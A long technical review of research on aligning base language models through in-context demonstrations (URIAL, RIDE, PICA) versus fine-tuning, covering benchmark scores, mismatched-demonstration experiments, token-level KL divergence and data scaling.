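Similar demonstrations closed about 72% of the gap on ordinary questions but only 17% on safety. One of Han's examples may explain the weaker safety result. When a user asked for a brutal roast with swearing, both sizes of Llama 2 sometimes declined and sometimes insulted the user. Of the five most similar stored questions, ChatGPT had refused two (requests for a dirty joke and a curse on someone) and answered the other three, which were harmless. Han suspects that this mix of refusals and answers caused the inconsistent behaviour. With retrieval, then, a model's response to a harmful request can depend on which stored questions are most similar to it.

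### Value impact

Hua and colleagues wanted to measure what a single example does to a base model's answers. The model answers a question q twice, once with example c in the prompt and once without it. GPT-4o rates both answers on the six qualities used in just-eval-instruct. For each quality v,

value impact of c on v = average over all q of [v(answer with c) − v(answer without c)]

If an example raised the clarity rating from 3 to 4 on half of the questions and made no difference to the rest, its value impact on clarity would be +0.5.

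The researchers used 50 questions from just-eval-instruct for these measurements and kept the rest for the final test, a safeguard that Zhao and colleagues' search lacked. The candidate examples came from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse.

Hua and colleagues read the highest-scoring example for each quality and identified four useful styles:

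| Style | Example that showed it | Value impact |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, numbered points and summary | A list of bands similar to Dawn of the Replicants | Clarity +0.79 |
| Human-like tone | The same list, which begins with "Sure" and ends by hoping the user finds something they like | Engagement +0.48 |
| Length | A complete letter asking a landlord to repair a window | Depth +0.60 |
| Refusal with useful information | A refusal to write insults about a classmate, with advice to talk to a teacher or counsellor | Safety +1.95 |

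A few examples are weak evidence for a theory of style. The landlord letter beat a numbered guide to making coffee by only 0.01 on depth, and it lowered clarity by 0.67. The researchers therefore ran a better test by changing the style of the same examples and measuring the effect.

### Rewriting by GPT-4o

The researchers took the 20 examples with the highest value impact from each source and had GPT-4o rewrite their answers. Each request contained an instruction, a model answer in the desired style and the pair to rewrite. These are the average value impacts of the 20 UltraChat examples, with the last column covering all six qualities:

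| Style of the answers | Helpfulness | Depth | Engagement | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Three parts | 1.19 | −0.42 | −1.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Longer | 1.60 | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Human-like | 1.24 | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| All three combined | 1.69 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Structure and length each made answers much less engaging when used alone. Combining both with a human-like tone raised the average value impact from 0.18 to 1.02.

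The combined style is close to URIAL's. Hua and colleagues gave GPT-4o a model answer about deep-frying a turkey, and the version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues tested includes a demonstration on the same subject. RIDE largely automates what Lin and colleagues did by hand.

Some of the benefit of rewriting may come from the information it adds. Hua and colleagues interpret the result as a causal effect of style, assuming that rewriting doesn't change the content, but it does in their own examples. The original coffee guide calls for water "just below boiling point", and the rewritten one adds a temperature of about 93°C. A short, hedged answer about the taste of durian became five detailed points, including comparisons with custard, garlic and caramel.

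Rewriting mattered less for the SORRY-Bench examples. The refusal style raised their average value impact on safety from 1.93 to 2.19. In the classmate example, the rewritten refusal is identical to the answer the researchers started with.

### The search for a set of three

Examples can overlap or clash, so the researchers also searched for good combinations. They ranked the rewritten examples by average value impact and started from the top of the list. They swapped one example at a time for a lower-ranked one, measured the value impact of the whole new set, and made further swaps from that set. If several replacements in a row for the same example made the set worse, they stopped trying candidates further down the list.

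This produced three sets of examples, each preceded by URIAL's original rules. Every set contains the coffee guide and an answer about mining in Latin America. The third example is the durian answer in one set and a refusal to insult the classmate in the other two. One refusal goes on to give eight tips for behaving well online, and the other is a single paragraph.

The initial ranking mattered much less than the rewriting. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times, each time starting from 20 randomly drawn examples per source. The best RIDE set had an average value impact of 1.53, and its random counterparts averaged 1.43. That small lead may be inflated, because the researchers used the same 50 questions to rank the examples and to compare the sets.

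### Scores on just-eval-instruct

Here are the average ratings for Llama-2-7B on the remaining questions, out of 5:

| Prompt | Average |
|---|---|
| URIAL's rules alone | 2.98 |
| Highest-ranked examples, not rewritten | 3.31 |
| Examples chosen by similarity | 3.38 |
| Examples chosen by entropy | 3.51 |
| URIAL | 4.15 |
| Best RIDE set (with the one-paragraph refusal) | 4.16 |

The entropy method picks the three examples that make the new question most predictable to the base model. It was the best of the simpler methods, but scored 0.64 points lower than URIAL.

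RIDE's automatic procedure is useful because it matches URIAL's carefully handwritten prompt here, but it didn't bring Llama-2-7B any closer to a tuned model than URIAL did. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, the best RIDE set scored 4.60 against URIAL's 4.50. On OLMo-7B, another base model, it scored slightly lower than URIAL, at 3.48 against 3.51. OLMo's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers had to cut some of the numbered points from RIDE's examples.

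The comparison is unfair to choosing examples by similarity. Han's method could choose from thousands of examples, while Hua and colleagues' version had only a few dozen, so the closest ones may not have been very close. Hua and colleagues also describe this pool as containing the rewritten examples, but the similarity method more likely used the original answers. Otherwise its score of 3.38 is hard to explain, because rewritten examples drawn at random did almost as well as RIDE's own.

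Hua and colleagues also rated answers to AlpacaEval's questions on the five ordinary qualities, from 1 to 5. These ratings aren't comparable with AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates. Mistral scored 4.56 with RIDE's durian set and 4.34 with URIAL. (The paper's abstract swaps this result with the one for just-eval-instruct.) AlpacaEval and just-eval-instruct share many questions, so the two tests aren't independent.

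RIDE also made Mistral's answers to AlpacaEval's questions about 41% longer, at 277 words compared with 197. Hua and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the higher ratings, because another RIDE set produced longer answers but scored lower. On Mistral, however, the two sets' answers differ by less than one word on average. OLMo provides slightly stronger evidence for their argument, because two RIDE sets beat URIAL there with slightly shorter answers.

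### Refusals and informative answers

RIDE's three sets differ only in the third example, which makes them a convenient test of what a refusal does. "Ordinary" is the average of the five ratings other than safety:

| Examples | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, safety | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE, no refusal | 4.17 | 2.81 | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| RIDE, refusal with eight tips | 4.05 | 4.17 | 4.56 | 4.50 |
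| RIDE, one-paragraph refusal | 4.10 | 4.45 | 4.53 | 4.89 |
| URIAL | 4.10 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 4.89 |

Replacing the durian answer with a one-paragraph refusal lowered Mistral's score on ordinary questions by 0.11 points and raised its safety score by 0.76. For Llama, the drop was 0.07 and the gain 1.64. The trade-off is mostly between safe answers and long ones. Mistral's largest loss was in depth, from 4.42 to 4.16, and its answers became about 50 words shorter. Its rating for factual accuracy fell only from 4.49 to 4.43, and Llama's rose. Hua and colleagues describe the trade-off as a conflict between factuality and safety, but their "factuality" covers all five ordinary ratings.

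The wording of the refusal also affects safety. Both versions decline to insult the classmate, but Mistral scored 0.39 points higher with the shorter one. Perhaps a refusal followed by a long list looks too much like the other two examples, and the model copies the list more readily than the refusal.

Mistral scored a fairly high 4.13 without any refusal example, but the rules in all three sets forbid harmful content and permit the assistant to decline controversial topics. The score shows that Mistral could often follow these rules without seeing a refusal. It doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmful requests without the rules, from pretraining alone. Lin and colleagues had a similar result with Llama-2-70B, which scored 4.88 on safety with the rules and only the renewable energy example, compared with 1.50 unprompted.

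Smaller or weaker models seem to need the refusal example more. With the same rules and no refusal, Llama-2-7B scored 2.81 and OLMo-7B scored 1.79. One refusal isn't always enough. Llama scored only 2.55 on safety with the set of highest-ranked examples that GPT-4o had not rewritten, even though that set also included one from SORRY-Bench. The paper doesn't explain this.

Even a model that refuses without an example might have seen chatbots refuse during pretraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says we can't rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other language models' outputs. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. Running RIDE's three sets on a model like that would tell us more about the effect of ordinary pretraining text.

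A safety rating also doesn't measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests, or whether it would still refuse a harmful request after the user reworded it.

### The claim to beat the tuned version

Hua and colleagues say that their results "conclusively show" that a prompted base model can outperform its tuned version. They tested this on one pair of models:

| Model | just-eval-instruct | AlpacaEval questions | MT-Bench, both turns |
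|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned version (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1) | 4.03 | 4.09 | 6.59 |
| Base model, RIDE without a refusal | 4.55 | 4.56 | 6.74 |
| Base model, RIDE with eight tips | 4.55 | 4.52 | 6.43 |
| Base model, RIDE with a one-paragraph refusal | 4.60 | 4.47 | 6.52 |

Only the set of examples without a refusal wins on all three benchmarks. Its lead on MT-Bench is 0.15, not much more than the usual noise, and it is the least safe of the three sets.

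The tuned model was easy to beat. Its makers call it "a simple and preliminary demonstration" in *Mistral 7B* (2023) and say they fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets, with no proprietary data. Hua and colleagues suggest it may have had no dedicated alignment training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it averaged 6.85 on MT-Bench, while the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 averaged 7.64.

URIAL had already beaten this tuned model by 0.19 points in Lin and colleagues' own test on just-eval-instruct. Under Hua and colleagues' judge and settings, URIAL scored 4.50 and the tuned model 4.03, a lead of 0.47. URIAL therefore already had most of RIDE's 0.57-point lead, and more than half of URIAL's lead appeared only when the judge and settings changed.

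The claim probably would not hold for Llama-2-7B. RIDE's best set of examples raised the base model's average MT-Bench score to 4.93, from 4.70 with URIAL's examples. Zhao and colleagues, using a different judge, found that the instruction-tuned version scored 1.70 points higher than the base model with URIAL.

Another problem is that GPT-4o rated the candidate examples, rewrote them, and then judged the final answers. If it rates friendly, numbered answers higher than people do, the procedure would select for that style and the final test would give answers in that style inflated scores. Using separate questions for the final test doesn't prevent this. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model may favour certain styles, and recommend human evaluation in future work.

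On MT-Bench, RIDE's example set without a refusal raised Mistral's ratings over URIAL's by between 0.55 and 1.05 points in humanities, science, roleplay and writing. Ratings in mathematics and reasoning did not change, and those in coding and extraction fell. This is what we would expect if the examples mainly improved presentation. But Llama-2-7B showed nearly the opposite pattern, improving in mathematics and reasoning and getting worse in humanities and writing. Each category also has only ten questions.

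Hua and colleagues also used another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check answers to MT-Bench questions that have a definite solution. Mistral got 42.5% right with RIDE and 32.5% with URIAL, and the other two base models also did better with RIDE. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 20 questions, each with a follow-up, so Mistral's gain amounts to around four answers. They didn't run this check on the tuned model.

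Human raters have judged a method similar to RIDE. *Take Off the Training Wheels* (2025) presents a way to align base models with less reliance on demonstrations, and reports results comparable to or better than those of tuned models. Computer science graduate students compared answers to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, and their preferences agreed with the automatic ratings. This supports the idea that prompting can match some tuned models, but the students didn't rate RIDE's answers.

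## What the examples tell the model: mismatched answers and first words

Hua and colleagues' rewriting tests showed that the style of a demonstration matters a great deal, but they didn't establish whether the model uses the pairing of each question with its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mismatching questions and answers. They and other researchers also found that when demonstrations are added to the prompt, most of the change in an answer comes in its first few words.

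### Breaking the link between question and answer

Zhao and colleagues started with URIAL's three demonstrations, and with a set of six that also included the three from their greedy search. They then spoiled these prompts in several ways. In one version, they removed the answers. In another, they moved each answer along by one place, so that a sum about selling clips might follow a question about frying a turkey. They also tried replacing each answer with one written for some other question, either from the same category (one coding answer for another, say) or from a different category. These are the first-turn MT-Bench scores for Mistral-7B-v0.2 in the first version of the paper:

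| Demonstrations | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 5.35 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 5.97 |
| Answers shifted by one | 5.04 | 1.80 |
| Random answers, different category | 4.13 | 1.74 |

With three demonstrations, mismatched answers lowered the score by 0.75 to 2.86 points. With six, the drop was much larger, and two of the prompts brought the model close to 1, the lowest possible score. In the revised paper, Llama-3.1-8B's score similarly fell from 7.81 to 2.13 when the researchers shifted six answers by one place.

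The first version of the paper reported an unprompted score of 2.93 for Mistral, so the prompt with three questions and no answers seemed to do surprisingly well at 5.90. The revised unprompted score is 6.52, which means that this prompt and every other spoiled prompt in the table lower the score. With good decoding settings, a base model does better with no demonstrations than with mismatched ones.

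More demonstrations probably do more damage because they make the pattern clearer, whether good or bad. If every question so far has an off-topic answer, another off-topic answer is a reasonable continuation. Shifting the answers also creates a regular pattern, and a model that learned it might answer one of the earlier questions instead of the new one.

Random answers from the same category did the least damage of the three kinds of mismatch. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an answer's style has to suit its question, since an answer to a different coding problem still looks like an answer to a coding problem. The damage could also be smaller because a mismatch within a category is less obvious.

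### Why random labels do less harm

These results seem to contradict a well-known finding about classification. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 demonstrations of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The models still did clearly better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

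Random labels are sometimes right, about half the time on a task with two labels. Min and colleagues therefore also tested two of the models with labels that were always wrong. In three out of four cases, demonstrations with wrong labels kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct ones. In the fourth, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere generally lowered them by 3 to 16 points. When the researchers removed either the texts or the labels, leaving no pairs in the prompt, the model did about as well as it did with no demonstrations, or worse. They conclude that demonstrations mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to lay out a reply. The model already learned in pretraining that a favorable review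 goes with the word "positive".

Min and colleagues guessed that correct answers might be unnecessary for open-ended tasks too. They left this to later work because a fair test needs answers that are wrong for their questions but otherwise typical. Zhao and colleagues came close to this by using random answers from the same category, which lowered Mistral's score by 0.75 points with three demonstrations and 2.33 with six.

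However, the two experiments corrupt the prompt in different ways. "Positive" is the wrong label for a hostile film review, but it still answers the question, whereas a guide to frying a turkey doesn't answer a question about renewable energy at all. Min and colleagues' models also had to choose from a fixed set of answers, so unlike a model that writes freely, they couldn't go off topic however misleading the prompt was.

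A closer counterpart to a wrong label would be a fluent, on-topic answer with false facts, such as a list of renewable energy sources that includes coal and diesel. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment mainly shows that an answer must belong to its question, although they say that correct content is crucial. Min and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh that found a difference between mismatched and incorrect content in demonstrations with written-out reasoning, for tasks such as mathematics problems. Reasoning taken from a different problem hurt performance significantly, while reasoning with wrong equations did less damage than expected.

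### Answers without questions

If the wrong question does so much harm, we might expect a missing question to do some too. Zhao and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the tuned model, with URIAL's three demonstrations:

| Prompt given to the tuned model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 7.92 | 7.18 |
| Correct answers | 7.58 | 6.48 |
| Answers only | 7.53 | 6.85 |
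| Random answers, same category | 6.62 | 5.94 |
| Answers shifted by one | 6.09 | 5.99 |
| Random answers, different category | 5.69 | 5.50 |
| Questions only | 4.29 | 6.06 |

On the first turn, answers alone did as well as complete demonstrations, to within the noise. Questions alone did worst, because the tuned model sometimes answered every example question along with the new one.

A tuned model has already learned to answer questions, so this result is only weak evidence about base models. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, report that base models can also handle instructions when given demonstrations that contain only answers. Most of their experiments used fine-tuning, however. They trained four base models on answers with the questions removed, and found them nearly as helpful as models trained on full question-answer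 pairs. When the training data included refusals that explained a safety policy, the answer-only models refused harmful requests almost as often as the models trained on pairs, although their fine-tuning data contained no harmful requests.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with the 1,030 answers in the LIMA dataset. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the answers alone won 43.3% of comparisons against the same model fine-tuned on questions and answers, while the plain base model won 2.4%. OLMo-7B fine-tuned on the answers alone won 43.7%, which is useful because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining.

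The base version of Llama-2-7B can already match answers to questions about as well as the instruction-tuned version, which may explain how a model can connect the two when its training never showed them together. Hewitt and colleagues gave models a question and compared the probabilities of two good answers, one written for that question and one written for another. The base version gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model may fail to answer because it gives an even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as a second question. If so, seeing some good answers would make answers in general more likely, and the model could use its existing knowledge to produce one that fits.

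This would also explain why mismatched demonstrations are so harmful. The base model has already learned which answers go with which questions, and a mismatched prompt is evidence against what it learned.

Questions still help. On a test that breaks instructions down into separate requirements, An and colleagues' version of Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on question-answer pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. The model trained on answers alone also sometimes wrote a paragraph where a numbered list would have suited the request better. Extra questions without answers can help too, as they did when Zhao and colleagues added them to URIAL, but apparently only when the prompt also includes some answers that show how to reply.

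### Where in an answer the probabilities change

To find out where demonstrations have their effect, researchers compare a model's next-token probabilities with and without them at each point in the same answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens i of P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

P is the set of probabilities with demonstrations, and Q is the set without them. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more.

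Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, "Hello" and "What". The model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% with demonstrations, and 50% each without. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. Later in the answer, the probabilities of two other tokens might be 90% and 10% with demonstrations, and 88% and 12% without, which gives a divergence of only 0.002.

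Zhao and colleagues made this measurement on Mistral-7B-v0.2, using 25 questions and answers from SkillMix. At each step, the model predicted the next token with and without URIAL, given the same question and the same preceding part of the SkillMix answer. The two predictions differed considerably for the first few tokens, but the divergence then quickly dropped to about zero.

Fine-tuning had a more lasting effect. After training on just three SkillMix examples, the model differed from the base model throughout the answer, and by more on average than the model with URIAL did. Training on 4,000 examples increased the difference further. But SkillMix has only about 4,000 examples, so that model had almost certainly trained on the 25 test answers, which may have exaggerated the difference.

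*Take Off the Training Wheels* reports the same early peak for demonstrations, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 100 UltraChat conversations. As a control, it also compares two different sets of demonstrations. Removing the demonstrations changed the probabilities at the start of the answer, while swapping one set for another left them similar. The early change must therefore come mostly from something the two sets share, such as the way their answers open.

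The effect of the demonstrations probably fades because the model increasingly follows the answer it has already written. Once the text reads "Hello! Here are five common types of", the model can continue in the same manner without examples. A bad opening would also make the rest of the answer worse, which may be why mismatched demonstrations lower scores so much.

### How often base and tuned models agree

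In a similar test of the effects of tuning, Lin and colleagues had the tuned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions. They then gave the base model the text before each token of the answers and checked how it ranked that token. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. For three pairs of models of about this size, they reported that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, slightly less than the 7.8% these figures imply.

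Many of those tokens were words like "Hello", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", which set a tone, introduce a caution or begin a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on names and facts. Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

The base model always had the tuned model's text in front of it, so these figures don't mean that it would write 78% of the same answer by itself. If it had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the others, it would match the tuned model for ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. One different word can also change the rest of an answer, as when a model writes "Sure" where the tuned model would have written "Sorry".

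Lin and colleagues found that the divergence between base and tuned models shrinks as an answer goes on, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models stay different throughout. The two results are partly compatible, since a divergence can shrink without reaching zero. Lin and colleagues also measured the divergence on answers the tuned model had written, while Zhao and colleagues used SkillMix answers, which neither of the models they compared had written.

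Fine-tuning can also make a model more confident without changing the token it ranks first. If fine-tuning raises the more likely of two tokens from 60% to 95%, the divergence is about 0.33, nearly as large as in the "Hello" example, but greedy decoding would pick the same token before and after. A divergence that persists late in an answer therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning has changed what the model writes there.

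Hewitt and colleagues wrote three simple rules for adjusting Llama-2-7B's token probabilities. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. None of them depends on what the question is about. With these rules and no demonstrations, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4%. An equally good model would win about 50%.

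### Removing the examples after ten tokens

If demonstrations matter mainly at the start of an answer, a program should be able to remove them once the model has written the start. This is the idea behind Progressive In-Context Alignment (PICA), the method presented in *Take Off the Training Wheels*. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the demonstrations, the new question and a separator, which is a few tokens marking where the answer begins. It then writes the first ten tokens of its answer in the usual way.
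2. Meanwhile, the program saves the model's hidden states for the separator. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for one token, and the model can draw on it when it processes later tokens. The program saves the hidden states from the first several layers.
3. The program deletes the demonstrations, leaving the question, the separator and the ten tokens.
4. As the model processes this shorter text, the program replaces the separator's hidden states in those layers with the saved ones. The separator then carries some of the information from the deleted demonstrations.
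5. The model writes the rest of the answer.

The researchers also tested each half of the method on its own. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's questions. The opponent and judge differ from those in the standard AlpacaEval 2.0, so these figures aren't comparable with the win rates Zhao and colleagues report.

| Set-up | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
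|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 11.74% | 15.20% | 22.55% |
| Demonstrations throughout | 15.00% | 37.61% | 40.35% |
| Saved states only | 13.73% | 24.43% | 37.61% |
| Demonstrations for ten tokens only | 16.23% | 34.91% | 39.73% |
| PICA | 21.57% | 40.15% | 44.33% |
| Official tuned version | 17.49% | 38.60% | 43.30% |

Keeping the demonstrations for only the first ten tokens, with no saved states, preserved 88% of their benefit on Llama-2-13B and 97% on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, this worked slightly better than keeping them throughout. The saved states alone preserved between 41% and 85% of the benefit. PICA began to outperform ordinary prompting at about eight opening tokens and improved little beyond ten.

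PICA also outperformed all three tuned models here, but on the larger Llama-2-70B it scored 45.31%, below the tuned version's 47.19%. Its lead over ordinary prompting may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose how many layers to save based on AlpacaEval win rates, then reported their results on the same benchmark. The result for ten tokens only doesn't have this problem, because it uses no saved states.

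With PICA, Mistral-7B averaged 4.69 across the five ordinary ratings on just-eval-instruct, compared with 4.51 for its tuned version. Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.89, compared with 4.41 for its tuned version, and its safety rating was 2.09 against 5.00. The opening of an answer also doesn't fully determine the rest. On Llama-2-13B, removing the demonstrations after ten tokens lowered the depth rating from 4.37 to 3.60.

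Graduate students compared answers from Mistral-7B with PICA to answers from the model's instruction-tuned version. They preferred the PICA answers 35.4% of the time and the tuned model's 24.1% of the time, and called the rest ties.

PICA was also about five times as fast as keeping the demonstrations in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers had the models write exactly 4,096 tokens per answer, without other speed-up techniques. The speedup should be smaller for an ordinary answer of a few hundred tokens, because the model still has to read all the demonstrations before it starts writing. Storing the computation for a fixed prompt, as Lin and colleagues suggest for URIAL, would reduce the speedup further.

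### Ten tokens and the plateau

If the first ten tokens account for most of the effect, adding more examples can change little. Three examples can be enough to make a model open with a greeting and introduce a list, and a fiftieth could only make that opening slightly more likely. This fits the plateau that Zhao and colleagues found after 10 to 30 examples.

One weakness of the inference is that the measurements compare a few demonstrations with none, rather than with many, so they don't rule out that a long prompt affects later tokens in ways that a short one can't. Measuring the divergence between prompts with 3 and 50 demonstrations would test this directly.

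In the KL measurements, the model also had a good answer to read at every step, so it didn't have to recover from its own mistakes. Demonstrations might help it do that when it writes its own answer. PICA's scores are better evidence on this point, because they come from answers the models wrote themselves. But the researchers acknowledge that their benchmarks don't fully cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, where a mistake halfway through can ruin an answer.

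PICA also often did poorly on requests for lists, such as one for famous world music artists. The researchers found that in these answers, the divergence was usually higher at the start of each item than in the rest of it. Each item depends little on the one before. Items begin at different positions in different answers, so an average over many answers would tend to hide these later peaks. URIAL's demonstrations consist largely of numbered lists, and they may matter at more points in an answer than the averages suggest.

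Classification poses a more basic problem for the argument. A Banking77 label is only a few tokens long, so the demonstrations can only affect those tokens, yet thousands of demonstrations still help. An effect concentrated at the start of an answer therefore doesn't produce a plateau by itself. The plateau also depends on how much a model has to learn to get those tokens right, and telling 77 labels apart takes far more examples than opening with a greeting.

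## The same examples as a prompt and as training data, over one and two turns

Adding demonstrations to a prompt soon stops improving a base model's answers. Either the extra examples contain little new information, or the model can't learn much of it from a prompt. To investigate this, Zhao and colleagues used the same SkillMix examples both as demonstrations in the prompt and as fine-tuning data. With a few dozen examples, prompting did at least as well as fine-tuning on the first turn of a conversation. But fine-tuning kept improving with thousands of examples, and it did much better on follow-up questions.

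### First-turn scores from 3 to 4,000 examples

The researchers reused the prompts from the scaling runs, with up to 50 examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B. The context window doesn't limit fine-tuning, so they fine-tuned on up to 4,000 examples, the whole of SkillMix. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times on Mistral and three times on Llama, usually with a new random set of examples, and scored the models on MT-Bench.

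On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning had almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples. The prompts could not hold more, but fine-tuning continued to improve with additional examples. On Llama, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples. It reached its best score with 20 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000, roughly a hundred times as many, to match or beat it.

This comparison is cleaner than the one with the official tuned models, which differ from the prompted models in both their data and how they learned from it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote SkillMix, and if GPT-4 favours answers in that style, the bias should help both methods here about equally.

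Zhao and colleagues say that fine-tuning on more examples, without any preference training, almost closed the gap to the official tuned versions. This claim fits the results for Mistral better than those for Llama. Llama's best random prompts scored at most about 7.6 on first turns, so a fine-tuned model that only matched them would still be well short of the official version's 8.27.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with Evol-Instruct, both methods scored clearly lower than with SkillMix, on both models and both turns. On first turns, three random Evol-Instruct examples did worse than URIAL's three, while three from SkillMix did as well as URIAL's on Mistral and better on Llama. This is stronger evidence than the AlpacaEval results that the dataset matters, because the Evol-Instruct examples were not mixed with URIAL's. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect in fine-tuning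 alone. When they trained a model on 2,000 answers from the website Stack Exchange, filtering the answers for quality and style raised its helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

### Training settings for very small datasets

Prompting's lead on Llama could mean that the model learns faster from a prompt, or that the fine-tuning was too gentle. Zhao and colleagues list their training settings for each dataset size, which lets us work out how many times training updated the weights:

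updates = epochs × (examples ÷ batch size, rounded up)

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the batch size is the number of examples that contribute to each update.

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 42 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 78 |
| 300 | 6 | 8 | 228 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 128 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 128 | 240 |
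| 4,000 | 15 | 128 | 480 |

With ten examples or fewer, training ended after about a dozen updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also low, at 0.000002 for Mistral and 0.000004 for Llama. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned similar models with a learning rate of 0.00001. Their settings give about 150 updates for 100 examples, nearly twice as many as Zhao and colleagues' 78. They also report that batch size strongly affects performance when the dataset is small.

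The KL measurements showed that fine-tuning on three examples changed Mistral, but the training may still have been too weak to get the most out of a few examples, especially on Llama.

The settings also change abruptly between 300 and 1,000 examples. The data more than triples, but the number of updates falls by almost half. On Llama, fine-tuning caught up with prompting only after this point. With other settings it might have caught up at a few hundred examples, so the figure of 2,000 to 4,000 is uncertain. The prompts weren't the best possible either, because the researchers chose the examples at random.

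Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that settings like these explain much of the disagreement in earlier comparisons. Some studies that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five epochs. Some that favoured fine-tuning had used different numbers of examples or different model sizes for the two methods.

Their own experiment used artificial languages, in which a fixed grammar generates strings of symbols. They tested 18 open models with up to 1,024 example strings. They fine-tuned for up to 50 epochs, repeated the examples up to 16 times in the prompts, and compared each method at its best setting. A model did well if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones.

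Fine-tuning was generally better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. Prompting results also varied much more from model to model, which makes it less surprising that Zhao and colleagues got different results on Mistral and Llama, and suggests that a third model might differ again. But the artificial languages are new to the model, whereas a base model's training data already contains many helpful answers, so the results may not carry over to assistant behaviour.

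No published study appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' matched comparison on base models from 2025 or 2026.

### Gains from more training data

Fine-tuning can also plateau. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on larger and larger sets of filtered Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness stayed about the same, even with 16 times as much data. The researchers concluded that varied questions and good answers matter more than quantity.

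Raghavendra and colleagues instead measured accuracy on tasks where an answer is right or wrong. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of each task, and found that accuracy closely followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Under this law, ten times as much data always multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 10^(1/b). The table shows what the fitted curves give for Llama-3-8B:

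| Task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 35.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| Questions that take several steps | 20.9% | 28.1% | 34% |
| Following constraints (Conifer data) | 45.7% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Following constraints (Dolly data) | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12% |
| Coding | 33.0% | 36.4% | 10% |

The two datasets for following constraints differ in quality. Conifer's instructions contain many explicit requirements, like those in the test, while Dolly's are simple questions, such as how to start running. Better data raised both the starting point and the rate of improvement.

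The curves are approximate. On the multi-step questions, the researchers measured 36% accuracy with 1,000 examples, while the curve gives 28%, and that test has only 100 questions. The curves also can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. But they describe steady gains over the range where Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness ratings were flat.

To explain the gains, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the models' wrong answers. Formatting errors mostly stopped declining after 100 training examples. Reasoning errors kept declining up to the full datasets of 7,500 problems for mathematics and 2,700 questions for the multi-step task (900 multi-step and 1,800 single-step). A short training run taught the models how to lay out a worked solution, but many of their solutions were still wrong.

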